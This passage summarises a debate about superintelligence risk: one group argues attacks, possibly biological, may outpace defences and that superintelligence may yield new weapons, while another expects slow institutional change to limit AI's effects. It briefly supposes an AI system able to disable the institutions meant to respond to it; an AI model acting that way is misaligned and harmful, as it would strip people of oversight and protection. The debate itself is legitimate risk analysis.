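Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to carry out than to defend against. Even where defence eventually has the advantage, attackers may get capable systems before defenders have secured everything. They also expect superintelligence to create new kinds of weapon.

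Kapoor and colleagues think the AI industry and some of its strongest critics both wrongly treat superintelligence as powerful enough to overpower every institution. They expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit what AI can do to society. If they are right, many failures will come slowly enough for people to respond, and the 99% figure is at least conceivable. But the figure would fall sharply for a system that could disable the institutions meant to respond, and nobody has measured how close any AI system is to being able to do that.
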